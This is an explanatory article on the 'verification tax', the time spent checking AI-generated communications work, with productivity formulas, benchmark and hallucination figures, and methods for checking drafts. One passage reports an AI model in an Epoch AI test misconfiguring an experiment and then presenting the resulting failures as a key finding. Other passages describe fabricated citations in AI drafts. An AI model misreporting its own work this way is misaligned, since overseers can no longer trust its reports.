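# The Ragan and Page finding that checking AI-generated work offsets its productivity gains

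## What Ragan and Page reported

Ragan Communications and the Arthur W. Page Society announced in December 2026 that the time people spend checking AI-generated work often offsets the productivity gains AI promises. They call this time a "verification tax". Their study is about communicators, the people who handle an organisation's public relations, internal messages, media contacts or executive statements. Many of them now write with the help of AI.

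Ragan is a Chicago company that publishes news for communicators, trains them and organises their conferences. The Page Society is a membership body for senior communications executives. The verification tax study is a trade body's research, not a university's, but the Society is easy to confuse with the Arthur W. Page Center, a research centre at Penn State University that works on ethics in public communication. The Center also publishes research on AI, as Penn State's *Scholar-practitioner collaborations shape latest Page Center insights report* describes. Mathews, in *Rochelle Ford, CEO of the Page Society, joins Page Center advisory board*, calls them "two different organizations", although Ford, who runs the Society, also sits on the Center's board.

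### The announcement

Ragan (2026) scheduled its Future of Communications Conference for 11–13 November at the Hyatt Regency in Austin, Texas, and expected hundreds of communications professionals. If the conference kept to its schedule, the audience there heard the finding more than two weeks before the press release, which is datelined Chicago, 1 December. Editor and Publisher, a trade magazine for the news business, posted the release on 2 December as *New Ragan and Page research exposes AI's hidden "verification tax"* (2026). That posting is the main public record of the study.

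It is unclear which session they heard it in. The advance agenda on the web page for Ragan's *Future of Communications Conference* (2026) listed data from three other projects: a survey with the polling firm HarrisX, Ragan's own benchmark report, and a survey of internal communicators with the email company PoliteMail. It listed nothing from Page, though several slots were still blank.

Ragan and Page define the verification tax as "the time required to fact-check and validate AI-generated work", and they weigh it against the gains in productivity. It is unclear whether they also count the time spent correcting errors. A communicator who finds an invented statistic in a press release, for example, must still track down the real one and rewrite the paragraph. On a bad draft, these corrections could easily take longer than the checking.

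In the release, Ragan and Page also write that AI recasts communicators as "reach strategists", whose job is to bring in revenue and limit risk through sound judgment and a grasp of the business. In the trade, "reach" is the number of people who see or hear a message. This claim is closer to a recommendation than a measurement, and it does not follow from the finding about time. A firm could accept that checking takes hours and still assign the checking to a junior editor or to lawyers.

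Ragan and Page extend the finding to other departments. They write that communicators are accountable for what an organisation tells its employees, customers, investors and regulators, but that the challenges communicators describe "apply equally" to functions such as legal and finance. The wording suggests that the evidence came from communicators. If so, applying it to lawyers and accountants is a plausible extrapolation. *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* (Gaetano, 2026) had reported the same pattern in accounting in July. But "equally" may be too strong, because two departments can both need to check their AI drafts without losing the same share of the time they saved.

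### Hallucination and verification

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that an AI model presents as fact, such as a made-up quotation or court case. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the model to a student facing a hard exam question. Training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so the model sometimes makes a plausible guess. Newer models may do this less, but Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that obvious hallucinations are the easy ones to catch, and that the trouble comes from mostly correct summaries and believable citations whose errors readers miss.

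Experienced professionals also miss AI-generated errors. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, describes an emergency motion that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, filed in a Manhattan bankruptcy court. The motion contained fabricated citations and other AI-generated errors that the firm's own review missed and opposing counsel caught. The case supports Ragan and Page's view that legal departments share the problem, but it doesn't show how long a proper check would have taken.

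Verification means establishing whether a draft is accurate and fit to use. For a press release, this involves tracing each figure to a document, confirming each quotation with the speaker, and judging whether the release will read properly to an investor or a regulator. Generating the draft in ten seconds does not make any of these steps faster. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in research, makes the same observation about science. An AI system may produce a literature review or a data analysis within moments, but a researcher may have to read the original sources, reproduce a result or consult another expert to find out whether it is reliable. This takes time even when the AI was right. How much time depends on how novel the material is, what evidence is available, how expert the checker is and how serious an error would be, so there is no fixed ratio between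 drafting time and checking time.

Checking also lacks a natural stopping point. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, observes that people generally know when something they are making is done. A checker does not, because the draft may or may not contain a mistake, and the checker cannot tell in advance what kind to look for or where. In the essay that Wilkins quotes, published by the Kansas Press Association as *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Feigh likens the work to supervising a very fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice and bears no responsibility for the consequences, which falls on the person who signs off. She attributes this point to the cognitive engineer David Woods, who described in 1985 how automation exercises practical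 authority over a task while a human remains responsible for the result.

### Earlier uses of the term

Frey used the term "verification tax" seven months before Ragan and Page, in the commentary that recounts the Sullivan & Cromwell case. The Taipei Times printed the commentary on 3 May 2026, and Social Europe printed it two days later.

Frey contrasts AI with earlier office technology. Spreadsheets could pass on bad inputs and search engines could return irrelevant pages, but they did not make up arithmetic or sources, so people who switched to them kept nearly all the time they saved. AI produces the written work itself, and its errors can look right. Frey concludes that wherever someone is accountable for an outcome, as in law or medicine, an AI output is a draft that a person must check, and the work shifts from producing to supervising. Net productivity is then the time saved in generating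 the draft minus the time spent making sure it is trustworthy. If AI saves a writer an hour and checking the result takes forty minutes, the gain is twenty minutes.

Frey is more careful than the release about the size of the tax. In the commentary, Frey writes that checking offsets the saving "partly—and sometimes entirely", depending on the task. AI can speed up work where errors do little harm and outputs are easy to test, but certifying the work becomes the bottleneck where mistakes do serious harm and correctness is hard to observe. Communications departments do both kinds of work. An error in an earnings statement can do far more harm than one in a staff newsletter caption, so the tax probably varies widely within the profession that Ragan and Page studied.

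Software engineers have a different definition. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write code, treats the Verification Tax as a ratio of costs:

$$V = \frac{T + R + S + W}{G}$$

V, the tax, is the combined cost of automated testing (T), human review (R), security checks (S) and rework (W), divided by the cost of running the AI (G). This ratio cannot show whether AI saved money, because it leaves out what the work would have cost without AI. Suppose an agent writes a change for $2 and the checks and repairs cost $30. The tax is 15, but if a programmer would have charged $200 for the same change, the team saves $168. If the agent instead costs $20, the checks and repairs again cost $30, and the programmer would have charged $40, the tax is only 1.5 but the team loses $10.

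Figures for the "verification tax" from a software team and a communications department may be unrelated. The software paper warns that a low tax can be dangerous if a team reached it by skipping tests or approving work without proper review, and this applies to communicators too. The sensible aim, on this view, is to reduce the effort of checking without lowering the standard of reliability.

Other writers have used similar terms. Feigh's "verification burden" includes mental effort as well as time, and the "verification debt" in the title of the paper on research is checking that people have put off. The general idea was familiar by December, but Ragan and Page could add evidence on how often checking offsets the gain for communicators, and by how much.

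### What is public about the study

Searches in early December 2026 found no published report of the study and no coverage of it by Ragan, its news site PR Daily or Page. They also did not reveal the sample size, who took part, whether Ragan and Page used a survey or interviews, whether anyone measured hours, or what "frequently" and "offset" mean. Some of these details may appear further down the release or in a report for members. Ragan (2026) reserved the full 30-page version of an earlier AI study for members of its Center for AI Strategy and its Communications Leadership Council.

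The gap matters most for the word "offset". Suppose AI cuts the drafting of a press release from two hours to 20 minutes, saving 100 minutes. Fifteen minutes of checking would offset part of that saving, leaving the writer 85 minutes ahead, while 100 minutes would offset all of it. "Offset" fairly describes both cases, but they would lead a manager to opposite decisions about buying the software.

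"Frequently" is also ambiguous. It could mean that checking cancels out the gain on a large share of the tasks communicators give to AI, or that many communicators have had this happen at some point. Under the second reading, AI could still save time on most tasks.

Ragan and Page write that the tax offsets the gains "promised by artificial intelligence", but promised gains may never have existed. If a vendor promises to save a team ten hours a week and the team saves four, checking may account for the missing six hours, or the vendor may have exaggerated. To separate the two, a study would have to record both the time people saved before checking and the time they then spent on checking.

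The findings would also depend on who took part. If Page drew on its own members, the respondents were senior executives, who probably approve more drafts than they write. They would know firsthand how long checking takes but have less direct knowledge of how much time AI saves in drafting. Junior staff who draft all day might report larger gains, or smaller ones if they do most of the correcting. Hours estimated from memory are also weaker evidence than hours that were timed.

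Ragan has taken part in research with a fuller public record. HarrisX's *AI is reshaping the communications industry* describes a joint survey, conducted online between August and October 2025, of 400 US executives: 125 chief executives and 275 communications leaders. The stated margin of error is 4.9 percentage points either way. Assuming a random sample, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure between about 45% and 55%, and results for the chief executives alone have a wider margin of nearly nine points either way. The information now public about the verification tax is not enough to make the same calculations.

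The finding could still be right despite the missing method, and Frey, Feigh and Gaetano all describe something similar. But for now the release is good evidence only that two organisations close to the profession consider checking a serious burden. It isn't enough to estimate the size of that burden or to claim that communicators would be as well off without AI.

### The organisations' interest in the finding

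Ragan and Page both serve communicators, and both say AI has made communicators' judgment more necessary. Ragan also sells to them directly. The membership offered at Ragan's *AI Certificate Course* includes tutorials, coaching and access to advisers, and the Austin programme had a workshop on building human review into AI-assisted editorial work. In the spring, PR Daily's *AI is here to stay* (2026), a preview of Ragan's survey of nearly 900 communicators, had already warned that AI might not be the "productivity engine" the profession was promised.

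Ragan sells AI training, so it has little to gain from news that AI is useless. It also sells professional development, so the finding it announced, that AI needs a skilled person to check its work, suits its business about as well as any finding could.

Page is more interested in the standing of its members. In Communicate magazine's *The big interview Rochelle Ford*, Ford recalls that Arthur W. Page, the Society's namesake, told his chief executive that he would be an adviser and not a publicist. Ford places this in the 1940s and 1950s and adds that the profession has been "pushing beyond media relations for decades". The release's "reach strategist", who has a feel for revenue and risk, looks a lot like that adviser. The case for giving communicators a larger role is much older than generative AI, and the Society would very likely have made it whatever the study found about checking time.

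A month before the release, Sharon O'Dea (2026) criticised this kind of message in *Comms has a Cope Problem*, describing a "thriving market" in telling communicators that AI cannot replace their empathy, judgment or grasp of organisational context. O'Dea accepts that these abilities are important, but considers the conclusion that they make communicators' jobs safe entirely unsupported. The same objection applies to "reach strategists", because an employer who learns that checking offsets the gains from AI has as much reason to look for ways of needing fewer checkers as to value the people who check.

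## How checking time reduces the time saved

Whether an AI draft saves time depends on four quantities. H is the time the task takes by hand, G is the time it takes to prompt the AI and get a draft, V is the time spent checking that draft, and R is the time spent on rework, which means correcting, rewriting or redoing it after the check. The gross saving is H − G, which is roughly what a software demonstration shows. The net saving is what remains after checking and rework:

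$$\text{net saving} = H - G - V - R$$

The offset share is the fraction of the gross saving that checking and rework use up:

$$\text{offset share} = \frac{V + R}{H - G}$$

Frey's formula, in the Social Europe commentary, subtracts a single amount for making the draft trustworthy. Keeping V and R separate is helpful because R falls when the AI makes fewer mistakes, but V may not, since even a correct draft needs checking.

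### A press release

Suppose a press release takes 120 minutes by hand. With AI, the writer spends 15 minutes on prompting and drafting, 45 on checking and 20 on rework. The gross saving is 105 minutes and the net saving is 40. Checking and rework take up 65 of the 105 minutes saved, so the offset share is 62%.

Another 40 minutes of checking or rework would bring the net saving to zero. Checking might rise from 45 minutes to 85 because the lawyers want a source for every claim. Rework might rise from 20 minutes to 60 because the chief executive dislikes the quotation and the writer has to redo that part. The saving also shrinks as H falls. Someone who can write the release by hand in 80 minutes gains nothing from the AI, while a colleague who needs 120 minutes and uses the same tool in the same way saves 40.

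H, the time it takes to write the press release by hand, and V, the time it takes to check the AI draft, must cover work of the same standard. People check their own writing too, and a careful writer would confirm the chief executive's quotation whoever drafted the release. If H includes only the drafting, but V includes all the checking needed to make the release fit to publish, the calculation overstates how much checking reduces the time saved.

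### When the writer discards the draft

Some drafts are not worth repairing. The writer reads the draft, gives up on it and does the task by hand. If p is the chance that a draft is usable, the expected time is

$$G + V + (1 - p)H$$

The writer spends G and V every time, and H as well whenever the draft fails. AI breaks even when this total equals H, which happens at

$$p = \frac{G + V}{H}$$

For the press release, the break-even share of usable drafts is 60 divided by 120, or 50%. If 80% of drafts are usable, the expected time is 84 minutes and the writer saves 36. If only 30% are usable, the expected time is 144 minutes and the writer would finish sooner without AI.

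The time per release varies widely around the average. At p = 0.8, four releases in five take an hour and the rest take three. A writer whose latest release took three hours may well report that checking cancels out the gain, even though AI saves that writer time overall.

Short tasks tend to lose their time savings first, because part of G and V is fixed. Even for a short task, the writer has to explain the audience to the AI, find the source documents and read the result closely enough to sign it off. If a staff notice takes 20 minutes by hand, and using AI takes 5 minutes of prompting and 10 of checking, the drafts have to be usable 75% of the time to break even. For a ten-hour report with half an hour of prompting and two hours of checking, the break-even rate is only 25%.

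When a task is slow to check, it also takes a smaller drop in the AI's success rate to wipe out the time saved, and sometimes the AI saves no time at any success rate. For example, most of the work of writing a two-page summary of a long contract by hand is reading the contract, and a checker who wants to be sure of the summary has to read the contract too. Once G + V exceeds H, even an AI that is always right takes longer than doing the task by hand, unless someone decides to trust it without checking.

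### OpenAI's calculation

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used measured review times in this kind of calculation. GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew the full set of 1,320 tasks, covering 44 occupations, from their own jobs. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

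The professionals reported that these tasks took them 404 minutes on average, and reviewers from the same occupations validated the estimates. Graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a task the first time they saw it, as measured by monitoring software. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model in the test, produced its work in about four and a half minutes. Counting only drafting time, it was 90 times faster than the professionals, which is presumably the basis for the "roughly 100x faster" claim in OpenAI's announcement.

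Patwardhan and colleagues then assumed that a professional reviews the AI's work and, if the work is not good enough, redoes the task from scratch. For p, they used the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the AI's work to the human's, which was 39% for GPT-5. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The professional saves 44 of the 404 minutes and works 1.12 times as fast as without AI. Checking and redoing therefore offset 89% of the gross saving.

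They also worked out what happens if the professional keeps asking for new drafts, and reviews each one, until a draft is good enough.

| Model | AI's work preferred | Speed-up, drafting only | Speed-up, one try, then redo | Speed-up, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

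A figure below 1 means the work takes longer with AI. The break-even success rate with these times is about 28%, and GPT-4o's rate was well below that. Repeated tries with GPT-4o made the work take even longer, because each one took almost two hours to review and seven in eight failed.

This estimate is a calculation; nobody timed professionals doing the tasks with AI. Some of its assumptions are unfavorable to the AI. A draft can lose to an expert's work and still be usable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If professionals redid only that share of the losing drafts, p would be about 0.82 and the speed-up about 2.2. The graders also had to rank competing pieces of work and write out their reasons, which probably takes longer than deciding whether one draft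 is usable.

Other assumptions favour the AI. The four and a half minutes exclude the time a person spends writing the prompt, and GDPval's prompts supply context that a worker would normally have to gather. The calculation also assumes review is perfect. H is uncertain too. The calculation uses 404 minutes, but a summary elsewhere in the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks. With the longer time, GPT-5's speed-up on one try would be about 1.24.

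The most important assumption is that every failed draft must be completely redone. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time AI saves, replaces this assumption with a range. GPT-5's speed-up is 3.56 times if failed drafts take no time to fix and 1.12 times if they all must be completely redone. Review time limits the upper figure, however good GPT-5's work is. A professional who spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft cannot finish 404 minutes of work more than about 3.7 times as fast, even if the draft appears instantly.

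Short tasks need a higher success rate to break even, but they are also where the models in GDPval succeeded most often. Success rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

The plain-text results are the most relevant to communicators and the least encouraging. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports success rates on plain-text tasks of 22% for GPT-5 and 14% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Both are below the 28% break-even rate, but that rate is based on average times for all tasks, and the text tasks may have been quicker to review.

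### What newer models change

Success rates have since risen a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3%.

OpenAI has not updated this figure in its later announcements. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, gives only Elo ratings, which rank models against each other. The top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is 254 points above GPT-5.5, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about four comparisons in five. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score, as EconoTimes (2026) pointed out. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that produces the ratings, now ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first on its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. Today's best models would therefore probably score above 84.9% against professionals, but a ranking of models doesn't measure how often a professional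 would accept their work.

Putting 84.9% into the 2025 formula, with its times unchanged, reduces the expected time from 360 minutes to about 175. The speed-up is then 2.3, and the offset share falls from 89% to 43%. Most of this improvement is probably real, but part of it comes from counting ties as successes, which the 39% for GPT-5 excludes.

Redoing failed drafts takes 246 of the 360 minutes with GPT-5, but only 61 of the 175 with GPT-5.5. Checking takes 109 minutes with either model, so with GPT-5.5 it is the largest part of the total. Raising the success rate to 100% would save only the 61 minutes spent on redoing drafts, and any further saving would have to come from checking faster or checking less.

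It may be reasonable to check less. Lijo models checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up an error, so a sensible checker stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later work on average. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix if found, and ten hours to fix if missed. The checker should spend about 20 minutes on a draft when half of all drafts contain an error, 9 minutes when one in twenty does, and none when fewer than about one in 118 does.

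In this model, each tenfold cut in the error rate removes the same number of minutes of checking, until checking stops being worthwhile. Where errors are serious enough, going from 90% accuracy to 99% saves as much checking time as going from 99% to 99.9%, though the first improvement looks much bigger. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer rather than on people. The reviewer checked more when told to expect more errors, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either every figure or none, so the model's smooth decline in checking time may not describe real checkers very well.

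All of this depends on what counts as usable. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. By that standard, p on those tasks would be close to zero, even for models that do very well on GDPval. Epoch's staff might still save time with them, because a draft below the standard may need an hour of repair rather than a fresh start.

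### Three meanings of "offset"

The phrase "frequently offset", in the release that Editor and Publisher posted, could mean that checking uses up some, all, or more than all of the gain. In the press release example, 65 minutes of checking and rework leave the writer 40 minutes ahead, and 105 minutes use up the whole gain. At 130 minutes, the offset share is 124%, and the job takes 25 minutes longer than without AI.

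These claims need different evidence. The claim that checking uses up some of the gain is true almost by definition if AI drafts faster than a person and anyone spends time checking the draft, so only the amount is interesting. The figure of nearly 40% from Workday, a business software company, is an example. To show that checking uses up all of the gain, a study also needs a credible figure for H, which is hard to get from people who no longer do the task by hand. To show that work takes longer with AI, a study needs a comparison with people working without it, as in the trial where experienced programmers were slower with AI tools.

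The word "frequently" creates another problem, because counting tasks and counting hours can give opposite impressions. Suppose a communicator uses AI for a photo caption and a white paper. The caption takes 10 minutes by hand and 2 to draft with AI, and then needs 12 minutes of checking and rework, an offset share of 150%. The white paper takes 600 minutes by hand and 30 with AI, and then needs 150, an offset share of 26%. Checking wiped out the gain on half of the tasks, and the average of the two shares is 88%. Yet across both tasks, checking took back only 162 of the 578 minutes saved, or 28%. Lijo recommends working from total hours, since that is what a manager wants to know. A survey that asks people how often checking cancels the gain would measure something closer to the share of tasks than the share of hours.

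### What the sum leaves out

Time saved is only one reason to use AI. A writer who still spends the full 120 minutes on a release may prefer the AI-assisted version because it is clearer or because the AI suggested a better angle. The team may also produce things it would never write by hand, such as a version of the release for each regional office. These have no H to save, so every minute of checking adds to the team's working time, but the regional offices may be glad to have them.

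Learning to prompt and check well also takes time. If a communicator spends 20 hours learning and then saves 40 minutes on each release, the first 30 releases only make up for that time. But G, V and R should all fall with practice. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their figures for repeated tries are too pessimistic, because professionals would improve their prompts and review faster.

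The calculation also ignores differences in pay. Suppose a junior writer on $40 an hour saves the 105 minutes and does the 20 minutes of rework, while a director on $100 an hour does the 45 minutes of checking. The team saves 40 minutes, but the arrangement costs it about $18 more, assuming the director would not have read a draft written without AI so closely.

The director's other work has to wait, too. *Queue &amp; AI* (2026), a mathematical model of teams that share limited human attention, counts this delay as a downside of reviewing. If six drafts are waiting for one editor, spending an extra ten minutes on the first makes each of the other five wait ten minutes longer. In this model, a draft with a low enough risk of error is not worth reviewing when the queue is long.

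The most serious omission is the error that gets through. Skipping the check sets V to zero and makes the net saving look its best. Even a conscientious check misses things, and each miss also flatters the sum, because nobody spends time repairing an error that nobody found. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) has a formula that allows for this. When a worker hands a whole task to AI, the chance of a good result is

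$$p_a + (1 - p_a)\,\phi\,p_w$$

Here $p_a$ is the chance that the AI gets the task right, $\phi$ is the chance that the check detects a failure, and $p_w$ is the chance that the worker gets the task right by hand.

In the press release example, 80% of AI drafts are usable. If the check catches 70% of bad drafts and the writer gets 95% of releases right by hand, about 93.3% of releases come out right with AI. That means 1.7 more in every 100 go out with an error than if the writer wrote them all by hand. The expected time is about 77 minutes, a saving of 43 minutes, compared with 36 when the check was perfect. The extra 7 minutes come entirely from bad drafts that the writer didn't notice and so didn't rewrite.

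Lijo proposes a break-even point for such errors, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. Here that is 43 minutes divided by 0.017, or roughly 42 hours. If an error that gets out takes less time than that to put right, AI still saves time overall. Correcting a wrong date in a staff newsletter would take far less, but a wrong profit figure in an earnings release could easily take more, since lawyers, investor relations staff and executives would all have to deal with it.

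## What goes wrong in AI drafts and how they are checked

Wrong profit figures and invented reports are among the easier errors to catch, because a checker can look up the figure in the accounts and search once for the report. Omissions take much longer to find, because the checker has to know the subject well enough to notice that an important fact is missing.

### Errors that matter in communications

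AI drafts sometimes contain invented facts, quotations and sources. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to partly refund the Australian government for a 237-page report with apparent AI-generated errors, including citations to non-existent papers and a misattributed legal quotation. Fahn and Li, who describe the case in an essay published by the University of Hong Kong, acknowledge that the report's broad conclusions may have been defensible. The errors still led to repair work, a loss of trust and friction over the contract.

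Invented quotations have long been part of public relations. A press officer commonly writes a sentence for the chief executive, and it becomes a genuine quotation once the chief executive approves it. An AI can write the sentence well, but the quotation is a problem if nobody asks the chief executive to approve it, or if the AI attributes a made-up remark to a customer who never agreed to be quoted.

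A draft can also cite a real source that does not support the claim. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test at Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A checker who only compared the 22% with the data would have missed the wrong explanation, because the number was correct. A communicator might find the same fault in a press release that cites a survey of chief executives as evidence of what "most workers" think.

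Outdated figures are a similar problem, except that the source supported the claim when the source was published. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's model at the top of the firm's main ranking. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A press release that cited the October page three weeks later would have quoted a reliable source accurately and still been wrong. Headcounts, job titles and customer numbers go out of date in the same way, and an AI that works from last year's press releases will copy the old details.

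Checking only what a draft says will not reveal what it leaves out. A release might report that operating profit rose 30% without mentioning that most of the increase came from selling a building. Newer models do not always omit less. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one coding test. Artificial Analysis found that the score fell because the model was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers.

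Finally, a draft can get every fact right and still cause a legal problem. US law protects listed companies from some investor lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided the company identifies them as forecasts and attaches meaningful warnings. An AI told to make a paragraph more confident may change "we expect the plant to open in March" to "the plant will open in March". Both sentences rest on the same information, but the edit deletes words on which that protection depends. Another US rule, Regulation FD, generally bars a listed company from giving important unpublished information to selected investors or analysts before it tells everyone else. An accurate AI-written briefing for one analyst could break this rule if the AI drew on results that the company had not yet released.

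### How often current models make things up

Artificial Analysis measures made-up facts with a test called AA-Omniscience. At its launch, the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields including business, law and health (Artificial Analysis, 2025). It penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance, which removes the reward for guessing that Kalai and colleagues blame for hallucination.

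The figure that gets most attention is the hallucination rate. In autumn 2026 it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. It's easy to read this as meaning that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false, which is not the case. The definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

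The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model guessed wrong instead of admitting that it did not know.

Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of questions correctly. It gives a wrong answer to 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all questions. On the remaining 37% or so, it declines or gets part of the answer.

The same can be worked out for other models, because the test's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, so it gets about 65% right and 17% wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right with a net score of 67, so about 12% of its answers are wrong and its hallucination rate is about 57%. GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Fable 5.2 on correct answers, so its share should be between 65% and 79%.

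| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65–79% | 59% | 12–21% |

Which of these models is best for a communicator depends on how serious a gap is compared with an error. Fable 5.2 answers 21 more questions in every hundred correctly than Carbon, but it gives about seven more false answers. False answers look like correct ones, so a checker has to test every answer to find them, whereas a gap is visible and someone can fill it.

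A low rate doesn't by itself make a model useful to a writer, because a model can keep its rate down by declining nearly every hard question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the test.

The rates do not fall steadily from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and GPT-6 Astra scored 50% on the revised test. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, guesses more often, with a rate of 59%. The rates also vary with reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% is for high effort, and its rate at medium effort is 4%.

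The questions behind these percentages are hard by design and test what a model can recall, whereas a communicator usually supplies the facts. The percentages therefore don't estimate how many claims in a press release will be wrong. They are more relevant when the supplied facts run out, for example when the model needs a market size or a date for the background paragraph. Some models will mostly leave a gap there, and others will quite often guess.

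*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, found more problems with sourcing than with accuracy in AI answers about the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. In 31% of the answers, the sourcing had serious problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Major accuracy problems, including outdated information, appeared in 20%. Some answers still named Francis as pope after his death. The answers date from spring 2025, before any of the models in the table existed, so the percentages are probably too high for today's models. The comparison is still useful for communicators, because their work also depends on recent facts and correct attribution.

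### How models do on whole pieces of work

Writing a report or a release takes more than recalling facts. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which is closer to what a communications department does. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

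A score of 65% can overstate how much of the work is done because, as Hong and colleagues point out, the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. When Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one, it produced a chart with too much information to be useful. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

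The November round included newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong reported that again none of the six met the standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A high rank on general benchmarks therefore doesn't justify sending out a model's drafts unchecked.

These results are subject to a selection effect. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks leave the test once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready. The results are good evidence that models still fall short on work that Epoch finds hard to hand over, but they are weak evidence about routine work. A communications department could likewise find that AI can handle its monthly event listings but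 not its annual report.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had early access to Fable 5.2, considers it close to expert level on much computer-based work. It still falls well behind people in places, but in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and has become harder to describe. Fable 5.2 gets 12% of AA-Omniscience questions wrong, which need not contradict Mollick, because the test measures difficult recall rather than performance in an expert's daily use. If Mollick is right about ordinary work, checkers will find fewer errors. The errors that remain will be ones that a quick search does not catch, such as a weak argument or a badly chosen emphasis, and finding them takes someone who knows the subject.

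### How to check a draft

A proper check begins by splitting the draft into claims. Suppose an AI writes: "Northfield, Europe's largest maker of industrial pumps, increased revenue by 12% to €340 million last year after opening plants in Poland and Spain." This sentence makes at least seven claims: that Northfield is Europe's largest maker of industrial pumps, that its revenue was €340 million, that this was a 12% increase, that the figures are for last year, that it opened a plant in Poland, that it opened another in Spain, and that the plants opened before the growth. Many readers will also take "after" to mean that the plants caused the growth. Splitting the sentence takes a minute or two and keeps the checker from approving all of it after confirming only the revenue.

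The checker then traces each claim to a source, which should be the original record and not an article or old press release that repeats it. The €340 million is in the accounts and takes seconds to confirm. "Europe's largest" could take an hour, because the checker has to find out who measured it, in which year, and whether by revenue or pumps sold. The answer may be in a market report that Northfield has not bought. If the checker finds no source, they have to decide whether to search further, soften the claim or cut it.

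Tracing a claim to its evidence takes longer in an AI draft than in the checker's own writing, because the checker has no memory of where the claim came from, as they would if they had taken a figure from an email themselves. Citations shorten the search, but the checker still has to open each source and read enough to see whether it supports the claim.

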